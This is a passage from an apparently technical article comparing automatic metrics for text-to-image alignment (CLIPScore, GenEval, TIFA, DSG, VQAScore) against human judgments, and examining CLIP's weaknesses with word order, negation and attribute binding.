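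GenEval, the metric introduced in *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), uses no language model. It runs an object detector that recognises 80 kinds of everyday objects. After the detector finds the dog and the bus, the program crops the image to each object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose one of 11 colours by zero-shot classification. CLIP labels the dog red, so the image scores 0, and the program reports that the dog has the wrong colour. GenEval checks counts and positions using the detector's boxes. The metric is precise, but it works only with prompts built from its own templates.

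The cropping and masking are essential. Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On prompts with two coloured objects, kappa was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole image and 0.49 when it was given each object alone on a grey background. Kappa between two people was 0.65. CLIP can therefore distinguish red from white reasonably well if something else isolates each object first.

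### Agreement with people depends on the task

Lin and colleagues compared these kinds of metrics on five collections of generated images that people had judged. ImageReward, included in the table, is a model trained on people's rankings of generated images:

| Metric | DrawBench | EditBench | COCO-T2I | TIFA160 | Pick-a-Pic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore (ViT-L/14) | 49.1 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 54.1 | 76.0 |
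| ImageReward | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| DSG (with LLaVA-1.5) | 78.8 | 69.0 | 76.2 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
| VQAScore (with CLIP-FlanT5) | 85.3 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 84.0 |

The columns don't all use the same measure. The figures for DrawBench, EditBench and COCO-T2I are AUROC, which is the same as the AUC in the previous section but given in percent. Here it measures how well the scores separate images that people accepted from those they rejected. Guessing gives 50, so CLIPScore did no better than chance on DrawBench.

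The TIFA160 figures measure pairwise accuracy, including ties. If people rated two images the same, the metric is right only if it gives them nearly the same score. Because each pair has three possible outcomes, chance is no longer 50, so the 54.1 doesn't mean "4 points better than chance".

The task on Pick-a-Pic is to choose the better of two images for the same prompt. CLIPScore looks much better there and even beats DSG. But Lin and colleagues used only 100 pairs, so the standard error is about 4 points and CLIPScore's lead over DSG could easily be due to chance.

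Still, it would make sense for CLIPScore to do best on Pick-a-Pic, which compares two images made from the same prompt. An AUROC mostly compares images made from different prompts, whose scores are only partly comparable.

Lin and colleagues tested a metric of their own, which calls for an outside check. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, provide one, although they have a metric to promote as well. They collected more than 100,000 human judgments on images that four generators made from about 2,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came from existing collections, and the other half were written to test particular skills. The table shows the Spearman correlation (another rank correlation) with people's ratings of single images on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often each metric chose the same image as people when two generators had received the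 same prompt:

| Metric | Ratings, existing prompts | Better of two, existing prompts | Ratings, skill prompts | Better of two, skill prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore (ViT-B/32) | 0.16 | 54.4% | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% | 0.32 | 53.2% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| VQAScore (with Gemini Flash) | 0.54 | 73.1% | 0.57 | 76.5% |
| Gecko (with Gemini Flash) | 0.58 | 72.2% | 0.59 | 78.8% |

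Of the five metrics, CLIPScore is the worst at rating single images, but it beats TIFA and DSG at choosing between two. This is probably partly because CLIPScore almost never ties. TIFA and DSG average a handful of yes-or-no answers, so they often give both images the same score, which can't match a preference. VQAScore also rarely ties, and it is far ahead of CLIPScore on both tasks, so its advantage isn't limited to the paper that introduced it.

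A third task was to rank the four generators, which is what most papers use a metric for. CLIPScore sometimes ranked the worse generator higher. TIFA, DSG and VQAScore never did, although they missed some real differences or showed differences where people saw none.

People's verdicts also depend on what they are asked, so a metric's agreement with people does too. On the existing prompts, the old generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came a close second when people rated images from 1 to 5 (0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the best at 0.68). When people instead answered DSG's questions about each image, it came last, at 0.76 against 0.83 to 0.86 for the others.

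### Images with a known number of errors

Saxon and colleagues sorted images by their errors instead of using ratings. They collected between 4 and 76 images for each of 165 prompts. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, an image that lacks the fruit or shows a blue shirt has one error, and an image with both faults has two. People may disagree about which single error is worse, but the image with both is clearly worse than either. A good metric should give lower scores as errors accumulate.

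CLIPScore did surprisingly well. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 71.4 with the number of errors (multiplied by 100; higher is better). DSG reached 79.6 and TIFA 77.9 when GPT-4V answered the questions, but 70.4 and 71.0 with the weaker model mPLUG. Saxon and colleagues had deliberately provoked some of the errors. On the errors that generators made by themselves, CLIPScore's 69.3 was almost equal to TIFA's 69.5 and not far below DSG's 73.0.

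Saxon and colleagues also report that CLIPScore separates images with different errors better than the question-based metrics do, scoring 90.7 compared with 85.0 for the best of them. This result is less convincing because they measured separation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, regardless of which group scores higher. The statistic also comes out high by chance when groups are small. There are only about 3.4 images per group, and two groups of three images with random scores and no ties would get 57 on average. Tied scores lower the statistic, which puts question-based metrics at a disadvantage. On a measure that does account for which group scores higher, DSG with GPT-4V scored 110.2 and CLIPScore scored 89.7.

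The result on ordering is sound, however, and it fits the rest of the evidence, because every comparison is between images for the same prompt. How far it extends to harder prompts is another matter. GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts that Lin and colleagues obtained from professional designers, has many prompts that require counting, comparison or negation. A follow-up paper, *GenAI-Bench* (2024), had people rate nine images for each of 800 of these prompts and let different metrics pick the best one. "Basic" prompts describe objects, scenes, attributes and simple relations, while "advanced" prompts also need skills such as counting:

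| Chosen image | DALL-E 3, basic | DALL-E 3, advanced | SD-XL, basic | SD-XL, advanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4.51 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 3.02 |
| Highest CLIPScore | 4.53 | 3.73 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| Highest VQAScore | 4.62 | 4.05 | 4.06 | 3.29 |
| Highest human rating | 4.89 | 4.46 | 4.41 | 3.70 |

Picking images by CLIPScore helped a little with basic prompts for SD-XL, the weaker generator. With advanced prompts, it did about as well as picking at random. VQAScore achieved roughly 40% of the improvement that came from picking by people's own ratings on advanced prompts. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because lucky ratings inflate the last row.

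This test is hard because nine images from one generator resemble each other more than images from different generators do. It is also realistic, because people often use such a metric to pick the best of several attempts.

### Which details does CLIPScore miss?

Ghosh and colleagues report a much more favourable figure for CLIPScore. They gathered five judgments on each of 1,200 images. Two generators made 800 of these, and the other 400 were web images that CLIP retrieved for the prompts. CLIPScore agreed with people about whether an image was correct 80% of the time, compared with 83% for GenEval and 88% for two people judging the same image.

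The comparison somewhat favored CLIPScore, because Ghosh and colleagues tried several CLIP models, used the one that agreed best with these judgments, and chose the best pass mark for each of the six types of prompt. Prompts of one type all follow the same template, such as "a photo of three dogs", so a pass mark can work much better on them than on free text.

Plain agreement also overstates how well a metric judges images when most of them are right, because a metric that passes every image will then usually agree with people. On prompts for one coloured object, CLIPScore's plain agreement was slightly higher than GenEval's, but its kappa was 0.23, compared with 0.45 for GenEval.

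GenEval's lead over the tuned CLIPScore comes mostly from counting, where it was 22 points ahead. If the images were spread evenly over the six types of prompt, counting alone would add 3.7 points to GenEval's average lead, more than the actual overall lead of 3 points. A caption in the same paper highlights position instead. A tuned CLIPScore can therefore come close to a specialised metric on simple prompts and still be of little use for checking how many objects an image contains.

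That weakness affected the ranking of generators. People judged 57% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 72% of those from IF-XL correct. GenEval's scores were 50% and 61%, respectively. The CLIPScores were 36.2 and 36.5, so close that most readers would consider the two generators equally good.

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 12 metrics on 2,400 images across eight types of prompt. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores for five of them:

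| Type of prompt | CLIPScore | ImageReward | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Left, right, above, below | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Depth | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Actions and similar relations | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
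| Number of objects | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Complex prompts | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

No metric is best on all eight types. CLIPScore is never among the best two of the 12, and it is especially weak on colours and numbers. But it beats TIFA on four types, and on left, right, above and below it beats four of the five question-based metrics that Kasaei and colleagues tested. This is more because those metrics handle position badly than because CLIP handles it well. With about 300 images per type, differences of a few hundredths mean little, and all the images come from generators of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 era.

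VQAScore has the best overall record here too, though it is mediocre on depth and shape. It is probably the best choice for anyone who can run only one slower metric.

### The slower metrics' own mistakes

A question-based metric can fail when it generates its questions, before it processes the image. Lin and colleagues found that DSG generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?" from the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily". Wiles and colleagues report that for "A bridge with no cars on it", DSG generated a question about whether there were cars. As a result, it gave each of four generators a score of 0.25, although people considered their images almost perfect.

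The Gecko metric is designed to prevent such errors. It first marks the words in the prompt that an image can show and writes a question for each, then uses another language model to remove questions that don't follow from the prompt. It also uses the probabilities of the answers, not just the most likely answer. Adding these changes to TIFA raised the Pearson correlation with ratings on the existing prompts from 0.32 to 0.51.

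The answers can also be wrong. When Lin and colleagues used DSG's questions on difficult captions, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". The choice of model matters a great deal, since replacing GPT-4V with the small model Fuyu in Saxon and colleagues' test cut DSG's correlation from 79.6 to 29.5. A TIFA or DSG score is therefore about as uninformative without the names of the models used as a CLIPScore is without its backbone.

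VQAScore has fewer components that can fail, but *GenAI-Bench* found that it miscounts large numbers of objects, overlooks small details and misreads ambiguous prompts, for instance by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. Its score also doesn't show what is wrong with an image. GenEval's results do, but its detector may merge overlapping objects into one and has trouble with clip art. The detector can count people but not their fingers, because fingers aren't among the 80 kinds of objects it detects.

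Kasaei and colleagues found that question-based scores for images from good generators often cluster near 1, which makes it hard to tell a good image from a better one.

All of these metrics can also react to changes that nobody can see. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, which leaves an image visually the same. All scores here are on a scale that multiplies by 100:

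| Metric | Average change | Largest change | Gap between Stable Diffusion 3 and 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 | 0.63 |
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 | 14.92 |
| DSG | 3.09 | 50.00 | 10.43 |

DSG's largest change stands out most, probably because a prompt had few questions and one or two answers flipped. CLIPScore looks worse when the changes are compared with the last column, which gives the difference between the average scores of a newer generator and a much older one. An invisible change to a single image moved its CLIPScore by more, on average, than the gap between the two generators. For VQAScore, the change was about 3% of the gap. Averaging over the 1,000 prompts cancels much of this noise, and CLIPScore ranked Stable Diffusion 3 first in all three runs with different random noise, but the order of the two lowest-ranked generators changed between runs.

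Because a metric can fail in so many ways, it is sensible to check it against people's judgments of the kind of images it will score. Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues (2026) did this in *JoLT* for a method that generates very large, detailed images. They reported the scores of a multimodal model trained as a judge because, of the metrics they tried, it agreed best with their user study on how well images matched their prompts.

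### Does making a generator safe make it less useful?

Developers who try to stop an image generator from producing nudity or other unwanted content also have to show that it still works for ordinary prompts. Most rely on CLIPScore and FID, the measure of realism. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 such safety methods, and the papers on 11 of them reported CLIPScore.

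One of the methods, DES, retrains the generator's text encoder so that unsafe prompts get embeddings close to that of a harmless text. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this cut the success rate of prompts designed to elicit unsafe images from 67.6% to 1.0%. FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23 (lower is better) and CLIPScore fell only from 26.5 to 25.5, suggesting that the change did little harm to the generator's output.

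By contrast, the TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative loss of 6.2%. It fell by 13.0 points on questions about food (from 84.1 to 71.1) but by only 1.2 on spatial relations. GenEval fell by 6.8%, and the share of images with the right number of objects fell from 36.9% to 31.3%.

Yousaf and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore is too coarse to notice such damage. Their own results for the other methods support a milder conclusion:

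| Generator | CLIPScore | TIFA | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 25.5 | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 24.6 | 69.9 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 23.8 | 62.6 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 22.4 | 60.7 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.3 | 60.1 | 38.1% |

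Apart from the tie between SLD and DES, CLIPScore ranks the generators in the same order as TIFA. Each one-point drop in CLIPScore came with a drop of 2.4 to 5.1 points in TIFA. CLIPScore did detect the damage, but a serious loss lowered the score only slightly.

A fall from 26.5 to 25.5 seems large, even though it is only 4%, because a bad generator wouldn't realistically score zero. In Zhang and Wan's comparison, Stable Diffusion 3 and 1.5 were only 0.6 to 0.8 points apart. This is only a rough guide, since the two papers may have used different backbones.

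CLIPScore's average can't show where the damage is. The average of 25.5 doesn't reveal that food is affected, and SLD has the same CLIPScore as DES although SLD scores 2.3 points higher on TIFA. CLIPScore can also rank individual images wrongly. In examples from Yousaf and colleagues, the safety-tuned generator left out a yellow beak or got the colours and number of some vases wrong, but its images still had higher CLIPScores than the original generator's.

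Yousaf and colleagues computed CLIPScore on images for COCO captions but TIFA on images for TIFA's own prompts, so some of the contrast between the two metrics may come from the prompts. Computing CLIPScore on the TIFA images as well would show how much.

A nearly unchanged CLIPScore is therefore weak evidence that a safety measure does not make a generator less useful. Developers who claim this should compare any drop in the score with the gap between known generators and with the variation between runs. They should also test objects, colours, numbers and relations separately and publish each result, because a loss of 13 points in one category can easily go unnoticed in an average.

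Most of the loss may be avoidable. Yousaf and colleagues found that DES had moved the embeddings of ordinary prompts closer together. Their spread, the average squared distance from their mean, fell to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food prompts. Categories that shrank more also tended to lose more on TIFA (correlation −0.86). If "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" get almost the same embedding, the generator has little information about how many dogs to draw. Yousaf and colleagues added two terms to DES's training loss, one to preserve the spread and one to keep similar prompts as similar to each other as before. With these terms, the generator scored 75.4 on TIFA and 26.4 on CLIPScore, close to the original, while attacks succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

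## How does the wording of a prompt change the score?

CLIPScore changes somewhat when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, though ideally it would stay the same. It should fall when the new wording no longer fits the image, but it may hardly change when swapping two words gives the sentence a different meaning.

### Templates

A template is the fixed wording around a label in zero-shot classification, such as "A photo of a ...". In OpenAI's 2021 test on ImageNet, using that template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label.

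OpenAI's researchers gave two reasons why templates help. First, single words are often ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and a "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete. For a collection of pet photographs, the prompt "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." worked well because it makes clear that the boxer is a dog. Second, the texts in CLIP's training data are usually sentences, so a single-word label is an unusual input.

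Averaging over many templates, known as ensembling, helped more, adding a further 3.5 points. The program puts each label into 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big ..." and "A photo of a small ...", and averages the 80 text embeddings. The average presumably keeps the label, which all the sentences share, and dilutes the rest. Ensembling takes no extra computation per photograph, because the program stores only one averaged embedding for each label.

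Averaging the embeddings of several versions of a label also raises the cosines a little. Suppose a photograph has cosines of 0.28 and 0.30 with two versions of a label, and the two versions have a cosine of 0.90 with each other. The average of the two text embeddings has a length of √0.95, or 0.975, so its cosine with the photograph is 0.29/0.975, or 0.297, slightly above the mean of 0.29. This hardly matters for ranking labels that are all averaged in the same way, but the result is not comparable with an ordinary CLIPScore.

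Captions and prompts are usually phrases or sentences already, so a template adds less. That may be why Hessel and colleagues saw only a slight improvement from adding the prefix "A photo depicts".

### Paraphrases

Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, measured the effect of paraphrases on image search. They took captions such as "A photo of a young female academic", reworded them in several ways, and checked how many of CLIP's top 100 images stayed the same:

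| Change | Top 100 images in common |
| --- | --- |
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% |
| "an image of" disappears | 79% |
| A synonym replaces one of the two attributes | 70% or 74% |
| Synonyms replace both attributes | 63% |
| A language model rewords the whole caption | 64% |

These overlaps don't measure how much the scores themselves changed. The images come from sets that vary only in attributes such as gender, so many of them probably have nearly equal scores, and a tiny change in score could push dozens out of the top 100. Some synonyms also change the prompt's meaning slightly.

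Schlegel and colleagues also report rank correlations below 0.04 between the complete rankings and conclude that CLIP's rankings are highly unstable overall. A correlation near zero means that two rankings are practically unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with overlaps such as the 89 images that stayed in the top 100 when "image" was changed to "picture". An error in the calculation seems more likely, such as correlating the images' identification numbers instead of their positions.

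Even a tiny change can matter, though. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024) shows that CLIP found different sets of images for two queries that differ only in the word "was". Further training of the text encoder on paraphrases made the results identical, but slightly worse for one of the two wordings. An option that requires no further training is to average the embeddings of several paraphrases, which should help for the same reason as averaging templates.

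### Wrong captions that score higher

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether CLIPScore falls when an otherwise correct caption contains a wrong detail. They had the question-answering model ALBEF answer questions about photographs, such as what colour the grass is. Whenever ALBEF was wrong, a language model turned the question and the wrong answer into one caption, and the question and a correct answer into another. This gave 38,383 pairs of captions that shared most of their words.

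CLIPScore was barely better than chance, scoring the wrong caption at least as high as the right one in 46% of pairs. People chose the wrong caption in 15% of a sample of 2,000 pairs. A check of 100 supposedly wrong answers found that 10 were right, so some of the labels were faulty. Faulty labels may explain part of the human error, but not CLIPScore's. If CLIPScore did no better than chance on those 10%, its error rate on the rest would still be about 46%.

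CLIPScore did far better on FOIL, where it caught 87% of swapped nouns, even though the correct and incorrect captions there also share nearly all their words. The score depends on which word is wrong. FOIL's swapped nouns name objects that aren't in the picture, whereas ALBEF's mistakes often name something that is. For example, when asked about the colour of a person's yellow trousers, a model like ALBEF might answer "red" because there is a red car nearby.

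An earlier comparison in the same study shows how much the kind of question matters. Ahmadi and Agrawal rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so these are not ordinary CLIPScores:

| Question | Average for right captions | Average for wrong captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What animal? | 0.544 | 0.436 |
| What sport? | 0.584 | 0.480 |
| What colour? | 0.466 | 0.454 |
| How many? | 0.468 | 0.475 |
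| What time? | 0.405 | 0.469 |

In this table, CLIPScore is much higher for captions that name the right animal or sport, only slightly higher for the right colour, and no higher for the right number. This pattern is plausible, but the right and wrong captions belong to different questions, so part of each gap may come from the images.

A nonsensical caption can also score higher than a true one. For a photograph of a giraffe on brown grass, "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.405 and "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736. Across 23,841 sets of captions, true captions averaged 0.501, captions with the answer replaced by an object from the picture averaged 0.526, and captions with it replaced by a random word averaged 0.458. The word "giraffe" makes a picture of a giraffe much more likely, and that apparently outweighs the absurdity of the sentence.

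The score also depends on the size of the object a caption names. For a photograph of a pizza with a knife, "There is a pizza" scored 0.632 and "There is a knife" scored 0.460, though both are true. Over 24,610 photographs, captions naming the larger object averaged 0.434 and those naming the smaller one averaged 0.396. Size may not be the whole cause, because large and small objects also differ in kind and Ahmadi and Agrawal did not control for how noticeable the objects were. But it is a plausible one, since people who caption a photograph tend to name what dominates it. A generated image that leaves out a small object from the prompt may therefore score only slightly lower.

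Two more tests negated the caption or shuffled its words. CLIPScore gave the negated caption at least as high a score as the true one in 41% of 80,530 pairs, and the shuffled caption in 34% of 214,354 pairs. UMIC, a metric trained to reject altered captions, failed on only 9% of the shuffled captions. It still failed on 46% of the wrong answers and 44% of the negations, so its training helped it detect scrambled sentences but did not make it detect changes in meaning reliably.

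### The same words in another order

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, removed the help that individual words give. Each of their 400 examples has two photographs and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores all four combinations. Here is an invented result:

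| | Photograph of plants around a bulb | Photograph of a bulb around plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.30 | 0.29 |

A model passes the text score if each photograph is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption. The model here passes, with similarities of 0.31 against 0.30 and 0.29 against 0.28. A model passes the image score if each caption is more similar to its own photograph than to the other photograph. The model here fails because the second caption is more similar to the first photograph (0.30) than to its own (0.29). It also fails the group score, which requires passing both.

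Whether a model passes the group test depends on three differences between averages. The matching effect is the average score of the two correct pairs minus that of the two wrong ones, here 0.30 − 0.29 = 0.01. The image effect is how much higher one photograph scores than the other, averaged over both captions, here 0.305 − 0.285 = 0.02. The caption effect is how much higher one caption scores than the other, averaged over both photographs, here 0. The model passes only if the matching effect is larger than the absolute values of both other effects.

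If the scores were random, each effect would be the largest a third of the time. The matching effect would be positive in half of the cases where it was the largest, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. Delisle and Perona (2026) get the same figure in *CompoSET* by counting rankings, since 4 of the 24 possible orders put both correct pairs on top.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
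| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

CLIP's group score can fall below chance even if CLIP tends to score neither the right pairing nor the wrong one higher. If the matching effect is close to zero, the image effect will almost always exceed it, and the group score will approach zero.

The image score is the relevant score for judging generated images because it compares images for a fixed text, and CLIP does worse on it. CLIP's image score was 0% on the few examples whose two photographs came from the same series. Those photographs resembled each other, as images generated from one prompt often do.

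Winoground also tests more than word order. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a photograph of a zebra. On examples that depend on unusual readings like this, people had a group score of only 41%.

### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

Winoground is too small to measure particular weaknesses precisely, so Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which has more than 50,000 cases, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. In each case, a model has to pick the right caption for an image. CLIP chose correctly between captions like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" 63% of the time. It was right 62% of the time when the wrong caption swapped two properties, turning a crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door. Guessing gets 50%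 on both tests. When the choice was between a caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP picked the original in 46% of cases on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, compared with 20% for guessing.

However, some of the wrong captions can be spotted without the image because they describe something implausible, such as grass eating a horse. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, gave only the captions from ARO and similar collections to two models, one that rated plausibility and one that rated grammar. On 9 of 10 tests, one of these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models. CLIP's errors are still failures, since it had both the image and the clue in the text, but a new model can get a high score on these tests just by learning to recognise odd sentences.

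To prevent this, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and plausible, and removed any that happened to be true. They then computed how much the plausibility and grammar ratings favoured each true caption over its wrong partner, and discarded pairs until the ratings favoured wrong captions as often as true ones. On the remaining 7,512 pairs, both text-only models got about 50%:

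| Change in the wrong caption | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION's ViT-bigG-14 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another object | 90.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Another attribute | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Another relation | 69.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Two objects swapped | 61.4% | 62.2% | 99% |
| Two attributes swapped | 64.0% | 74.9% | 100% |
| An object added | 77.2% | 92.2% | 99% |
| An attribute added | 68.8% | 84.5% | 99% |

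LAION's model has 17 times as many parameters as ViT-B/32 and was trained on five times as many image-text pairs. It is much better at detecting when an object in a caption has been added or replaced, but no better at detecting when two objects have been swapped. The swap test has only 246 examples, so the standard error is about 3 points, but an improvement as large as the 15 points for added objects would still have been visible.

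### Negation

SugarCrepe leaves out negation because a word like "no" would reveal which captions are wrong. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests negation with NegBench, which has 79,000 examples. In one part, a model chooses among four descriptions that affirm or deny that certain objects are present. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was a plain affirmation and 3% of the time when it was a negation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

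CLIP would produce this result if it ignored the word "not". Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct answer is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers is "This image does not include a dog". If CLIP ignores "not", the wrong answer fits the photograph better because it mentions the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that CLIP's embeddings for statements with and without a negation overlapped.

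Larger CLIP models and SigLIP did no better. Further training on captions with negations raised CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when the training included similar multiple-choice questions. In image searches with negated queries, the share with the right image in the top five rose from 48.0% to 57.8%, but training on ordinary captions from the same source raised it to 54.5%, so most of the gain did not come from the negations.

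For a prompt such as "a street with no cars", CLIPScore may give an image a higher score for containing cars. Question-based metrics reduce the problem only if the model they use handles negation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *NegVQA* that 20 vision-language models answered negated questions much less accurately than the original ones.

### Why CLIP overlooks word order

In training, CLIP picks an image's caption out of a batch of 32,768. If the image shows a horse eating grass, the batch may hold no other caption that mentions both a horse and grass, so CLIP can find the right one without using word order. It would need word order only if the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", and batches of random web texts almost never contain such a pair. The same is probably true of numbers and negations, since a batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in "three"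 and "four".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues supported this explanation with a search experiment. They scrambled the words of every caption in COCO and Flickr30k, or cut every image into pieces and rearranged them. Most models still found the matching item nearly as often as before. A model that treats a caption as an unordered bag of words can therefore do well at matching captions to images, the task CLIP is trained on.

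A simplified model shows what follows for the score. Suppose the text embedding were just the sum of one list of numbers per word:

"a white dog and a red bus" → white + dog + red + bus

"a red dog and a white bus" → red + dog + white + bus

The sums are equal, so the two prompts would have the same cosine with every image. Replacing "bus" with "truck" changes the sum, so a picture of a bus would fit less well. This is why CLIP can detect most replaced nouns on FOIL and SugarCrepe but still confuse which object has which colour.

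For some changes, real CLIP embeddings are close to sums, though not exact ones. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared the ViT-B/32 text encoder's outputs for original and altered captions, just before they are converted into final embeddings. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.943 for flipped colours and 0.992 for flipped relations.

CLIP also has to represent the whole scene in a single embedding. With 100 kinds of objects and 10 colours, it takes 110 separate facts to record which objects and colours are present, but up to 1,000 to record which object has which colour. An embedding can hold more facts than it has numbers if the patterns representing those facts overlap slightly, but CLIP's training does little to encourage using its 512 numbers this way.

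For simple scenes, lack of room in the embeddings is not the main problem, because each embedding already records which colour belongs to which shape. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports tests on images of two coloured shapes. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. But a simple classifier given only the image embedding named the colour of a given shape correctly in 96% of cases, and given only the text embedding, it was correct in 100%.

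A classifier that knows both colours but not which shape has which would be right about half the time, so that is a better baseline than the 12% expected from guessing among the eight colours. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to shapes, and the classifier then reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. It did clearly better on CLIP's embeddings, so they do record which colour belongs to which shape. But the image and text embeddings record this in different ways, so the cosine between them hardly reflects it. Multiplying the text embeddings by a fitted matrix aligned them better with the image embeddings and improved the results on ARO and SugarCrepe without changing the encoders.

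### What newer models have changed

The obvious remedy is to add the missing hard negatives to the training batches. These are wrong captions or images that closely resemble the right ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on COCO, adding similar images and, for every image, a caption with swapped words. Their model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy from 63% to 81% on ARO's relations, from 62% to 71% on its attributes, and from 46% to 86% on scrambled COCO captions.

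Much of this gain came from recognising odd sentences. Hsieh and colleagues compared the same further training with and without swapped captions. Including them raised accuracy from 69% to 94% on the older kind of swap, but only from 71% to 76% on SugarCrepe's fluent swaps.

Delisle and Perona tested whether newer models have overcome the problem by October 2026. Their collection, CompoSET, has 1,776 pairs of generated images that show the same scene with one edit, such as a red tin that becomes blue. On average only 8% of the pixels change, compared with 97% in Winoground and similar tests. This resembles the choice between two good candidates for one prompt. They used Winoground's group score, with its chance level of 16.7%, and compared 22 models that, like CLIP, encode images and texts separately. The table shows five of them:

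| Model | CompoSET | Winoground | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| NegCLIP | 7.0% | 8.0% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| CLoVe | 5.5% | 4.8% | 84.9% | 56.1% |
| DreamLIP | 13.7% | 11.5% | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| SigLIP 2, SO400M | 13.9% | 15.2% | 84.3% | 75.8% |

The best of the 22 models, Google's SigLIP 2, scores about three times as high as the old CLIP on CompoSET but is still below chance. NegCLIP, which was trained with wrong captions, scores 7.0%, up from 4.4% for the ViT-B/32 model it is built on. Delisle and Perona conclude that this training doesn't carry over to edited images, because NegCLIP scores lower than a CLIP model that reaches 7.8%, but that model has a different backbone.

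SugarCrepe++ shows a side effect of training with hard negatives. As *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains, each image in this test has two correct captions in different words, and both must score higher than the wrong one. CLoVe, another model trained with hard negatives, gained 6 points over CLIP on SugarCrepe but lost 9 on SugarCrepe++, apparently because it became more sensitive to any change in wording, including harmless ones. *No Hard Negatives Required* improved SigLIP on SugarCrepe by 7.67% without hard negatives, by adding training objectives that focus on the individual concepts in a caption.

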